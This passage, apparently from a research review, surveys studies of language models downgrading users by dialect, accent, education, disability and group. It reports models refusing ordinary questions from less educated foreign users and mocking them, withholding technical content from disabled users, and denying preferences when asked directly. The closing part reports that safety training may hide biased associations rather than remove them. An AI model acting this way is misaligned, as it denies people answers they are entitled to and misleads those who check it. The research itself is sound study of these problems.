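Kondapally and colleagues also trained models to give each dialect tweet the score its standard counterpart had received. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but less reliably when they rated tweets side by side. A company that tests its hiring tool on single applications could therefore miss a bias that appears when the tool ranks applications against each other.

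### Race or prestige?

African American English signals race and also has little prestige, so a low rating for its speakers could come from either. The German results show that a low rating doesn't require a difference in race. Bavarian and standard German don't signal different races, yet models rated the dialect writers as less educated. But Hofmann and colleagues report further tests in which a general dislike of dialects could not adequately explain the stereotypes about African American English. The two studies suggest that a dialect's low prestige is enough to lower a model's opinion of someone's education, and that a stereotype about race can lower it further.

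Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji designed a study to separate the effects of race and prestige. Their paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award at an AI ethics conference in October 2026. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four varieties of English. The table shows what to expect if models respond only to race or only to prestige.

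| Variety | Prestige | Rating if only race matters | Rating if only prestige matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | High | Higher | Higher |
| African American English | Low | Lower | Lower |
| Nigerian Standard English | High | Lower | Higher |
| Nigerian Pidgin | Low | Lower | Lower |

Nigerian Standard English is the informative case because it is prestigious and nearly all its speakers are Black. A low rating for it wouldn't prove racial prejudice, however, since a model might also look down on foreigners. Comparing the two Nigerian varieties avoids this problem. Their speakers have the same race and nationality, so a gap in ratings would point to an effect of prestige.

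The researchers had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, assess each speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate. They recorded how strongly each model associated the speaker with words such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "unstable", and collected more than half a million scores. Dalhousie News reports that the models associated different varieties with different stereotypes. This general result fits either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

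In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah said they chose housing because researchers had already documented the same prejudice in landlords. In American telephone experiments from the late 1990s onwards, callers who sounded Black got fewer viewings and less information, often before anyone had asked about their income. The three roles also let researchers test whether prejudice grows as the relationship becomes closer. A model that accepts someone as a tenant but not as a roommate may be responding more to social distance than to the person's apparent ability to pay rent.

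### Single words and spoken accents

A few words can be enough for a model to guess who is writing. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, studied an urban variety of Dutch with many words from the languages of migrant communities, such as "doekoe" for money. They tested 83 Dutch speakers and a range of models on whether they associated such words with people from a migration background. Both did, and the association was stronger in larger and newer models. It appeared when the researchers asked directly as well as when they used a word-sorting task. (What "implicit" can mean for a model is a separate question.)

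Linking Straattaal to migrants is largely accurate, since the variety developed among young people with family from Suriname, Morocco, Turkey and the Dutch Antilles, and making the link isn't contempt. But a model that makes it can then apply any stereotypes it has about migrants to someone who never mentioned their background. The study is evidence that models guess at background, and the German and American studies are evidence for the low opinion that can follow.

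*VIBE* (2026) tested whether audio models give different answers to people with different accents. It ranked the models by how much accent affected their answers, and the rankings were similar across two sets of recordings with different speakers and sentences (a correlation of .76). In the smaller set, which had 24 speakers, accent affected answers about four times as much when a model gave advice as when it reviewed a job candidate.

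This is good evidence that accents change models' answers, but weaker evidence of downgrading. The score measures how much the answers differ between accents, not whether they are worse for anyone. A model that suggested different holiday destinations to French and Korean speakers would have a high score without looking down on either group. Differences between individual voices could also account for some of the effect, because there are only 24 speakers and each has one accent. Lambert avoided this problem by having the same people record both versions.

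### Could something else explain the results?

Dialect may simply look informal or out of place. A manager might mark down a cover letter that reads like a text message, whoever wrote it, and spellings such as "cus" and "feelin" in the African American English tweets could have the same effect. Readers do draw conclusions about writers from their spelling. Oldenhof and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Rosseel in which people and models rated writers based on texts with and without unconventional spelling. The models' impressions of each writer's age, formality and carefulness correlated strongly with people's.

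Hofmann and colleagues tested this explanation by examining eight features of African American English one at a time, including the spelling of "-ing" as "-in" and grammatical features such as leaving out "is" and using "be" for habitual actions. Every feature brought out the stereotypes to some degree, and texts with more of these features brought them out more strongly. The researchers also report that the models did not react this way to all departures from standard English. The German passages weaken the objection further because they came from encyclopedia articles, which are formal in any dialect. They don't rule it out, since a reader may find an encyclopedia article in Bavarian odd because it's formal.

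*Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models, which score a chat model's answers during its training, generally preferred answers in standard English, even when the user had written in African American English. Informality is a better explanation of this result, which need not reflect a low opinion of the user. Many people would be annoyed by a chatbot that imitated their dialect, and a reward model that had learned this would give the same scores.

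Poor understanding of the dialect probably doesn't explain these results either. In the Hofmann study, larger models predicted text in African American English better than smaller ones did, yet had stronger negative associations with it. The training data may matter more. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic filters discard it as low-quality or toxic. Hofmann and colleagues add that some of what looks like the dialect online is parody. A model trained on this data would see relatively little ordinary use of the dialect alongside the mockery.

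A more technical objection is that the paired texts may differ slightly in meaning. In African American English, "she be late" means that she is usually late, so translating it as "she is late" changes a complaint about her habits into a remark about one occasion. If a model then rated her lower in the dialect version, it would be responding to the meaning rather than the dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that language models recognize matched standard and dialect texts as equivalent in meaning, which makes this an unlikely explanation for differences across thousands of pairs, though it could still explain the differences in some individual pairs.

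The versions also had different authors. People wrote the African American English tweets spontaneously, and paid workers translated them. For the German study, people wrote the dialect passages and GPT-4o produced most of the standard ones, so models that prefer machine-written prose would favour standard German for that reason alone. This objection does not apply to the results for labels, which involve no passages.

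*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) avoids the problem by rewriting every version. Two models each rewrote 3,000 consumer complaints in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles combined age, education, social class and an urban, suburban or rural background. This method treats rural and urban writers the same way, but a model's idea of how a poor rural person writes may itself be a caricature. People fluent in both varieties could write both versions themselves, much as Lambert's bilingual speakers made recordings in both of their languages.

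The last objection is that the tests force models to judge. A model has to give every possible next word some probability, so it can't avoid associating Dana with carelessness, and a prompt that asks for one writer per adjective doesn't allow the answer "I can't tell". Abdullah himself locates the bias in the probabilities rather than in the text a model produces, and a bias that never affected the text or a decision would harm nobody.

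The rating scale in the side-by-side study partly addresses this. A score of 1 meant that the tweet didn't show the trait, so a model could have given both tweets a 1 for stupidity. The difference between dialects also appeared when models rated each tweet alone. Some real tasks force a choice in the same way. If the library board asks a model which of two applicants should look after the budget, "neither" may not be an option, and Dana's "ain't" could be the only difference between them.

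## Do models talk down to some of the people who use them?

A model that marks down Dana's proposal for its dialect is judging her as a writer. It can also talk down to her as a user. This differs from expressing contempt for country people, because the reply doesn't have to describe anyone. Suppose she asks a chatbot:

> I live in a small village and I've just joined the library board. Why does our budget include depreciation when we don't pay it to anyone?

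A good answer would explain that depreciation spreads the cost of something like a new roof over the years the library will use it. The table gives some worse answers.

| Way of talking down | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Condescension | What a clever question! Don't worry, budgets confuse everybody at first. |
| Mockery by imitation | Well now, them numbers ain't near as scary as they look! |
| Over-simplification | It means that things get old. |
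| Unexplained refusal | That's one for your treasurer. |

Dana would notice the mock accent. But she might accept "It means that things get old" as the full answer, because she can't see what the chatbot would have told someone from the city.

### The MIT study of user biographies

The best-known evidence comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI. The researchers tested three models from 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. The models answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. A short first-person biography preceded each question, much as a chatbot's memory feature might supply details about a user. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country. As a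 control, the researchers also asked every question without a biography.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the control. The results on SciQ were less consistent, but accuracy generally fell furthest for less educated non-native speakers. In a separate test, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, so that only education differed. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly.

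| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Claude's accuracy fell by about 25 points when the Iranian user had little education. Llama lost accuracy with every biography and did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so the extra text may have distracted it. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed in this test, but it fell by two to three points in another test with less educated users from the United States, Iran and China.

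Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% in the control. It refused only 3.0% of questions from less educated Americans, so less education alone didn't raise the refusal rate. The other two models refused fewer than 2% of questions from any type of user.

The researchers found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. If the 43.7% also holds for less educated foreign users alone, about 4.8% of their questions got such a reply (43.7% of the 10.9% that Claude refused). The researchers labelled the refusals themselves, so their expectations could have influenced the labels unless they hid the users' biographies while labelling.

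Some refusals concerned weapons, nuclear power and drugs. Refusing to discuss bombs with a Russian user may show distrust rather than a low opinion of his ability. But Claude also declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation occurs, and suggested a subject closer to his interests, such as fishing. It answered the same question correctly for other users.

### Was Claude copying the user's style?

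GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies, some of them after being told to describe someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English". Poole-Dayan and colleagues print several of them in the longer 2024 version of the paper. Alexei, from a Russian village, writes that book learning is "not my strong", and Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, loves "fishin'" and "huntin'". The researchers acknowledge that these are caricatures and may have exaggerated the results. Claude's broken English might therefore have imitated the text it had just received.

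Another biography is evidence against this explanation. In it, Dr. Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai, says her English is "not so perfect, yes?" If Claude imitated broken English regardless of who wrote it, it should have imitated hers too, yet condescending or mocking refusals to highly educated users were very rare. This evidence is limited because the rate for highly educated users also includes those who wrote standard English. The pairs with matched language show that style can't fully explain Claude's loss of accuracy, but the researchers don't report how often its replies to those pairs were condescending.

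Role-play may explain the mockery better. The prompt was a biography followed by a question, with no indication that the biography described the user. In several replies, Claude speaks as the person in the biography. In one reply about investment, it says that people in "my village" don't worry about such things. In another, it refers to "us country folk" and boasts of skill at car repair and whittling, Jimmy's hobbies. These replies demean villagers, but Claude may not have been addressing one. Role-play could also lower accuracy, since a model playing someone with little education might choose the answers such a person would be likely to give.

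Imitation and role-play don't explain the refusals that are written in standard English and clearly address the user. One says that a question's terminology seems "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Replies like this are the study's best evidence of condescension.

A decisive experiment would vary education and style separately, make clear that the biography describes the user, and have people rate the replies without seeing the biographies. The table shows when to expect mocking replies under two explanations.

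| Biography | If the model copies style | If it looks down on less educated people |
|---|---|---|
| Professor, standard English | No | No |
| Professor, broken English | Yes | No |
| Farm worker, standard English | No | Yes |
| Farm worker, broken English | Yes | Yes |

If the mockery stopped when the prompt identified the biography as the user's, role-play would be the likely cause. People with little formal education should also write some of the biographies, because all the human-written ones in the study came from PhD students.

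No published study seems to have repeated this experiment on current models. The nearest newer study, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), took real requests for help with writing, had a model translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of skill, and collected replies from 34 open-weight models. The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes much, so newer models seem less likely to imitate broken English, at least in writing tasks. But prompts with weaker organization or vocabulary got replies with the same weaknesses.

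The replies to less fluent prompts were also worse overall. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the prompt, on a four-point scale, went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the reply's quality, on a five-point scale. Raising one aspect of the prompt from the lowest score to the highest could therefore add up to 0.42 points, about twice the gain that Zhou and colleagues associate with a model ten times larger. This disadvantages non-native speakers, but it isn't necessarily condescension, because a vague or badly organized request is harder to understand whoever writes it.

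### Replies to wording associated with women

Replies can also differ when there is nothing wrong with a user's English. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) used GPT-4 to write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that earlier research found more often in women's language: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed these features and was more direct.

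Four older models, including GPT-4 and Gemma 2 27B, generally gave less formal replies with shorter words and a lower reading level when the request used the language associated with women. The differences were clearest for emails and job applications. But the replies were equally polite and showed no difference on a word-based measure of confidence and authority. In Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026), Van Koevering says that a model asked to compare replies usually rated those to the direct requests as more authoritative and competent. This is weak evidence because judge models assess competence poorly.

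The models may have been matching the user's tone. Van Koevering and Field argue that this explains little, because the complexity of a request accounted for at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of replies, and the figure for formality in emails was only 3.7%. But these percentages don't measure how much matching contributes to the gap between the two versions. Replies vary mostly because the tasks vary, since a letter to a bank is more formal than a party invitation however the user asks for it. If the choice of version explained only 2% of the variation in formality, matching could explain all of that and still look unimportant. A better test would check whether the gap in replies remains when the requests are equally formal.

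If the scores covered whole replies, some of the difference may also come from introductions that the user would never send. In one of the paper's examples, the reply to a request beginning "Let's compose an email together" opened with a friendly offer to help before giving a draft, while the reply to the direct request was just the email.

Telling the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name had almost no effect. If the models were guessing the user's gender from the wording and writing more simply for women, a woman's name should have had some effect too. The test isn't conclusive, because the names left a much weaker trace inside a small Llama model than the wording did. Still, the results suggest that a man who hedges would get the same plain reply. If women hedge more often, they would get such replies more often, but because of their style rather than a low opinion of women.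 The plainer emails may also be better.

### Replies to disabled and older users

A low opinion of someone's ability leads to a worse decision in the hiring and dialect studies, and it may lead to a simpler answer for disabled users. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 500 questions from ten subjects, with and without a sign that the user was disabled. The sign was a sentence such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility" or an earlier request for help with something like screen-reader settings.

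In one example, a user asked for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, which finance specialists use to price options. The model gave the full derivation when the conversation didn't mention disability, but when the user had already asked about a screen reader, it compared options to insurance, left out all the mathematics and offered to go into more detail. Screen readers can handle properly formatted equations, so the user would have lost the derivation for no good reason. But a user who coded by voice got a full technical answer about blood pressure drugs.

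The researchers measured the loss of technical content in several ways. For mathematical notation, the score was

loss = 1 − (density of notation after disclosure ÷ density without it), or 0 if this is negative

In the Black–Scholes example, the density fell from 8.4 to 0.2, giving a loss of 1 − 0.2 ÷ 8.4 = 0.98. The average loss of notation across the study was 0.235. But because the score can't be negative, random variation alone can make the average positive. Suppose a model's density is, by chance, 5 without disclosure and 3 with it for one question, and the reverse for another. The losses are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2 although nothing has changed overall. The researchers generated only one answer per condition, so they can't show how much of the 0.235 is due to chance. They could estimate this by comparing two answers to the same question, both generated without disclosure.

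Reading level is better evidence because it can go up or down. It fell by about 0.9 of a school grade after disclosure, more than chance would easily produce. Some of this drop may come from having any earlier conversation, since the control had none. A control with an earlier question about an ordinary phone setting would have been a fairer comparison.

Upadhyay and colleagues also tested newer commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 66 cases chosen because the open-weight models had done badly on similar ones. The commercial models sometimes simplified their answers too, but we can't tell how often they do so from a sample chosen this way. Ten of the 30 worst results followed a mention of deafness or hearing loss, which is no reason to simplify a written answer.

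For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States. One had asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit their need for feedback that wasn't harsh, and it advised them to get better at handling criticism. A writing assistant also suggested describing this person as an author "despite having" multiple sclerosis instead of an author "with" it. Another participant kept getting warnings about losing disability benefits and called them "lectures".

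Several participants welcomed replies that took their disability into account, such as suggestions for wheelchair-accessible outings. Some also complained that models did too little of this. For example, an assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk after learning that the user had muscular dystrophy. Treating disabled users like everyone else would therefore not solve the problem.

Researchers have studied tone towards older users much less, although people often talk down to them. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) reviews evidence that older adults may find it harder to work out an unfamiliar word from its context, so explaining technical terms could help some of them. In *Helping the Helper*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) used language models to rephrase older adults' questions about technology. Younger helpers understood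 the rephrased questions better, and older adults found the resulting solutions easy to act on. Neither paper measures condescension. A simple test would be to send a chatbot the same question from users aged 38 and 78, then compare how much reassurance and praise the replies contain and how much detail they leave out.

### When is simpler wording condescending?

As with offers of help, the test is whether the model has any reason to use simpler wording besides the user's group. A request for simpler wording would be a reason, and so would Dana's remark that she is new to the board. The question itself is also evidence of how technical an answer the user wants. Someone who asks for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation probably wants mathematics, whether or not they use a screen reader.

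It also matters whether the model changes an answer's format, as when it writes an equation out in words for a blind user, or removes content, such as the derivation. One blind participant in the interviews tells the assistant to read documents "word for word", asking for the whole text rather than a summary. Offering more detail doesn't fully make up for a simplified answer if only disabled users have to ask for that detail.

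It is harder to choose the right level of detail when someone mentions an intellectual disability and then asks a graduate-level physics question. They may find a full derivation useless, but a simple summary may insult them. The model could give a short explanation followed by the derivation, which would add little length and avoid guessing. For a longer task, it could ask which the user prefers.

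The people a reply addresses are usually the best judges of its tone. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), disabled people in India called comments such as "Aww, I feel so bad for your children" deeply patronizing, while models' explanations largely failed to reflect their perspective. Automatic detectors of condescension are not reliable enough to replace human judges from the group addressed. But members of a group can disagree, as autistic people did about advice to stay home, so researchers should report the range of opinions as well as the average.

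Users are less able to notice missing content, because they see only their own answer. If a chatbot tells Dana that depreciation means "things get old", she may find the reply friendly. An accountant could discover what it left out only by comparing it with replies to city users, without knowing who received which reply.

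## Do models side against some groups or value their lives less?

A model could explain depreciation just as well to Dana as to someone from the city, but still side with city people when the two groups' interests conflict. Researchers have looked for this partiality by having models complete sentences about "us" and "them" and choose whose lives to save.

### Completing "We are" and "They are"

According to social identity theory, people tend to favour the groups they belong to and to distrust or dislike other groups. Even a trivial distinction, such as preferring the painter Klee to Kandinsky, can produce this favouritism. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in 77 models. Each model wrote 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and a classifier labelled every sentence positive,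 neutral or negative.

The researchers compared the two sets by their odds:

odds ratio = (positive "We are" sentences ÷ other "We are" sentences) ÷ (positive "They are" sentences ÷ other "They are" sentences)

Suppose 40% of a model's "We are" sentences are positive, compared with 26% of its "They are" sentences. The odds of a positive sentence are 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 for "We are" and 26 ÷ 74 = 0.35 for "They are", so the odds ratio is about 1.9. The paper would describe the "We are" sentences as 90% more likely to be positive, but the odds are 90% higher, while the share of positive sentences is about 54% higher.

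Of the 77 models, 56 could complete the bare phrases. Taken together, their odds of writing a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high after "We are" as after "They are", and their odds of writing a negative one were 2.15 times as high after "They are" as after "We are". The pattern was similar but weaker in people's writing. In four collections of web text of the kind used to train models, the ratios were 1.68 for positive sentences and 1.70 for negative ones.

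Chat models generally had lower ratios, though part of the drop may come from the prompt. Many of them couldn't continue a bare phrase, and a plain request to finish the sentence usually produced repetitive answers, so the researchers put a random sentence from the web before the request. Of the few models that could handle both prompts, some were less biased with the added sentence and one was more biased. The pattern also appeared in real conversations with chatbots, where the models' odds of a negative sentence were 1.57 times as high after "They are" and the users' were 2.58 times as high.

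Training text had a much larger effect. Hu and colleagues trained several small base models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The ratio for positive "We are" sentences rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the ratio for negative "They are" sentences rose from 1.83 to 6.50. One model trained on Republican tweets generated text about "the evil Democrats who have failed America", and its counterpart trained on Democratic tweets generated "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters." When the researchers removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the tweets before training, the resulting model was about as biased as the original, or less so.

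The completions are weak evidence of contempt, because "they" could be anyone and a sentence with negative sentiment may express sympathy rather than a low opinion. Also, many "We are" sentences on the web come from organizations advertising themselves, which would make completions about "we" more positive even if nobody disliked "them".

### Telling a model which side it is on

In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) gave five newer models the same two openings. The models wrote first with no assigned identity, then as an American conservative and as an American liberal. GPT-4.1 scored each "They are" sentence from 0 to 100 for hostility and each "We are" sentence for solidarity. The table shows the average hostility for four of the models.

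| Model | No persona | Conservative persona | Liberal persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 87.2 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 76.8 | 69.7 |
| Grok-3.0 | 60.4 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1 | 63.6 | 94.7 | 91.4 |

The liberal and conservative personas were both more hostile than the default, and the conservative persona was the more hostile of the two in every model. Liberal personas tended to show at least as much solidarity as conservative ones, scoring 92.2 against 76.3 in Llama-3.1. Prompting the models to write about the opposing party raised hostility by a further 9.1% on average for liberals and 7.7% for conservatives. OLMoE, a small open model, didn't fit the pattern, since its two personas were about equally hostile, at roughly 20 points, and its conservative persona showed twice as much solidarity as its liberal one.

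A model given a persona is imitating someone, so the persona's hostility isn't the model's default attitude. The same is true of the models that predicted weaker emotions for outsiders while playing a nationality. GPT-4.1's score of 87 shows how it portrays a conservative talking about opponents, and someone who doesn't ask for a conservative voice won't normally get one.

The imitation may still be unfair to the people imitated. If real conservatives are no more hostile than real liberals, the models are stereotyping conservatives. Prama and colleagues collected no sentences from either group, so they can't tell whether this is happening. Hu and colleagues found that Republican tweets increased bias more than Democratic ones, but people who tweet about politics aren't typical voters.

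The judge, GPT-4.1, is another source of doubt. Its scores differed from human scores by 12.6 points on average, more than the gap between the two personas in three of the four models. Averaging over many sentences wouldn't remove this error if GPT-4.1 scored one side more harshly. The default scores, with no persona, are also hard to interpret. In a separate analysis of how the texts used "they", the words most closely associated with it included "lovely", "gorgeous" and "dancing" when there was no persona, and "hypocritical" and "intolerant" for both personas.

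A persona also affects which values a model rejects. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) had older models rate their agreement with statements about individualism and collectivism. Giving a model one outlook lowered its agreement with the opposite outlook about three times as much, on average, as it raised its agreement with the assigned one. Republican and Democratic personas had a similar effect. But rejecting people's values is different from looking down on them. Also, a model that already agreed with most of its assigned side's statements had little room to agree more.

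### Political and religious groups without a persona

There is much more evidence about which policies models prefer than about how they describe the people who support them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had models choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 150 proposed American policies, and most models' preferences clustered on the left. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models. Five ranked a national abortion ban last, and several put a larger child tax credit near the top.

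A model that takes a side on an abortion ban could describe people on the other side as thoughtful or as callous. Dong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ChatGPT portrayed Republican values and leaders negatively, but criticism of politicians isn't the same as a low opinion of their voters. The clearest sign of downgrading for a religious group is still in *StereoTales*, where about half the models gave Christian characters no college education unusually often.

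A direct test would ask a model for the same ordinary stories about Republicans and Democrats, or about Christians, Muslims, Jews, Hindus and atheists, and score the characters' ability and honesty separately. It would also have to check for the insults typically aimed at each group. A test that looked only for "ignorant" might catch contempt for conservatives but miss a description of progressives as naive people who have never run anything.

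### From forced choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues used the same kind of forced choice to compare how much models value different people's lives. Each prompt described two outcomes, such as different numbers of people saved in different countries, and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always picked "A" would count as indifferent.

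They then gave every outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. Because choices vary, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ converts the result into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5. For each group, the researchers fitted a curve to show how utility rises with the number of people, N:

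utility = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a model can save ten country people or ten city people, and chooses the country people 71% of the time. If both utilities have a spread of 1, their means differ by 0.8, since Φ(0.8 ÷ √2) = 0.71. Let *a* be 0.5 for both groups, and *b* be 1.0 for country people and 0.2 for city people. Saving ten country people then has a mean utility of 0.5 × ln(10) + 1.0 = 2.15. Saving N city people has the same mean utility when 0.5 × ln(N) + 0.2 = 2.15, which gives N ≈ 49. The exchange rate is therefore about five city people for one country person.

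The model would still save the city people 29% of the time, yet its exchange rate is five to one because the curve is shallow, meaning its choices change little with the number of lives. With *a* = 1, the same preference would give a rate of 2.2 to one. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a weak response to numbers as well as from strong favouritism.

GPT-4o valued lives in Nigeria most, followed by those in Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Pirate Wires, an opinionated technology outlet, the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and about 20 for one Nigerian life. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny this preference when asked directly.

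The wording of the question gives some reason for caution, because a model might take the rescue of ten Nigerians as a sign that health care is improving in a country where it is scarce, and prefer that world without valuing any one Nigerian's life more. Mazeika later wrote that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

In Zhou and Ackerman's newer rankings, differences between religions look small beside differences in the number of people saved. In GLM-5.1, saving one Buddhist had a utility of −2.18 and saving 1,000 had a utility of 2.06. If its utilities follow Mazeika's curve, *a* is 4.24 ÷ ln(1,000) = 0.61. Saving one Christian scored −2.26, only 0.08 lower, so saving about 1.1 Christians would have the same utility as saving one Buddhist. In DeepSeek V3.2, Hindus scored lowest, and the same calculation gives about 1.5 Hindus for one Christian.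 The direction is fairly consistent across models, since saving one Christian was the lowest or joint-lowest outcome in five of the seven.

The blogger Arctotherium (2025) reported much larger gaps in other models, and found that most of them valued environmentalists and socialists above capitalists. In earlier tests by the same blogger, every model except Grok 4 Fast placed a much lower value on White people, men or both. If this result holds up, it should be called serious discrimination, as many people would call it if the targets were a minority. But the choice of label had a large effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest among groups defined by immigration and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two terms usually refer to the same people, so the method at least partly measures how pleasant a label sounds.

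### Does the ranking survive a change of task?

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, on the same kinds of choice in five contexts. In one context, the models saw only the question. In the others, they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and they made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

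In the first experiment, models judged which of two countries had "better vibes", cooler people, a longer life expectancy and so on. A change of context significantly altered 37% of the comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context also altered 37%, while rewording the question altered 10% and changing the randomness of the answers altered 5%. All five models moved towards poorer countries when writing the video script and towards richer ones when they saw only the question.

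This experiment followed up work by Kerche and colleagues, which found that GPT-4o-mini favoured rich Western places on such questions. Yet GPT-4o, a larger model that gave nearly the same answers in that work, valued lives in poor countries most. The two results are compatible because people who pity a group may rush to save its members without admiring them, so a high value on a group's lives is not evidence of respect for its abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* comes closer to measuring respect, since it asks newer models which of two people or countries they trust more.

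The second experiment compared 50 outcomes, including preventing a death or adding a year of life in seven regions of the world. The overall order hardly changed between contexts (average correlation .96), because models ranked curing Alzheimer's disease above owing money in every context. The order of the outcomes about human lives was less stable. For Qwen3, the correlation on these outcomes fell to .42 between the two contexts that differed most. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it never fell below .96, so some models rank lives consistently.

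Trhlik and colleagues tested exchange rates by dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another in each context. For a typical pair, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Their measure compares utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared numbers of lives, and it covers money and animals as well as people. The ratio can also exaggerate small changes in utility. For example, if the utility of saving a city person fell from 0.4 to 0.2 while that of saving a country person stayed at 2, the ratio would double from 5 to 10.

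If exchange rates between lives moved by a similar factor, a ratio of 20 to one would change in size but still favor the same group, while a ratio of 1.1 to one could easily reverse. The claim that models have stable values therefore still holds for the broad order of outcomes, and perhaps for the largest gaps between groups. It doesn't justify quoting a fixed relative value for an American or a Christian life without saying what the model was doing when it chose.

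### Do models act on these rankings?

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models would work harder to save the people they ranked highly. They asked the seven models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged best. Three judge models then compared the results without knowing about the promised outcomes. Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is no better than chance.

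The models could have done better work, because what they wrote after a direct plea for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Their rankings of lives don't seem to motivate them as a person's loyalties might.

Other behaviour may follow preferences more closely. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that the recipient of a donation affects how long models persist in the task that earns it. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations matched their preferences, although their performance on tasks mostly didn't. But models that give generous answers don't always act as generously. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave a partner's payoff more weight when researchers measured their preferences directly than when they played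 strategic games.

A preference between groups could most easily do harm when a model gives advice. If Dana's board asked a model whether to spend a grant on the village branch or the city branch, the model might recommend the same one every time, even if it writes equally well for both.

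## Has safety training removed the downgrading or hidden it?

If someone asks a chat model whether country people are less capable than city people, it will almost certainly say no. Training could have produced this answer in two ways. It may have weakened the model's association between country people and low ability, in which case the model should also treat a country person fairly when it writes about them or compares them with someone else. Or it may have taught the model to hide the association when a question looks like a test of prejudice. The association should then return when the question looks like something else, such as whether a rural or an urban library branch should get a grant.

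*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that safety training hides the association, which stays in place and still influences decisions. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because training can improve a model's answers to one kind of question without improving its answers to others. The dialect research also supports this explanation, since human feedback widened the gap between what models associated with Black people and what they associated with speakers of African American English.

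### Sorting words

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed two tests for models that already pass direct tests of bias. GPT-4 passed the direct tests easily. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer, 98% of the time it correctly replied that it couldn't tell. It also wrote about different groups with similar sentiment and treated them nearly alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

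The first new test adapts the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people connect groups with good or bad qualities. The model gets two labels and a shuffled list of words, and writes one label after each word, as in the studies of names and German dialects. In one answer, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects like this:

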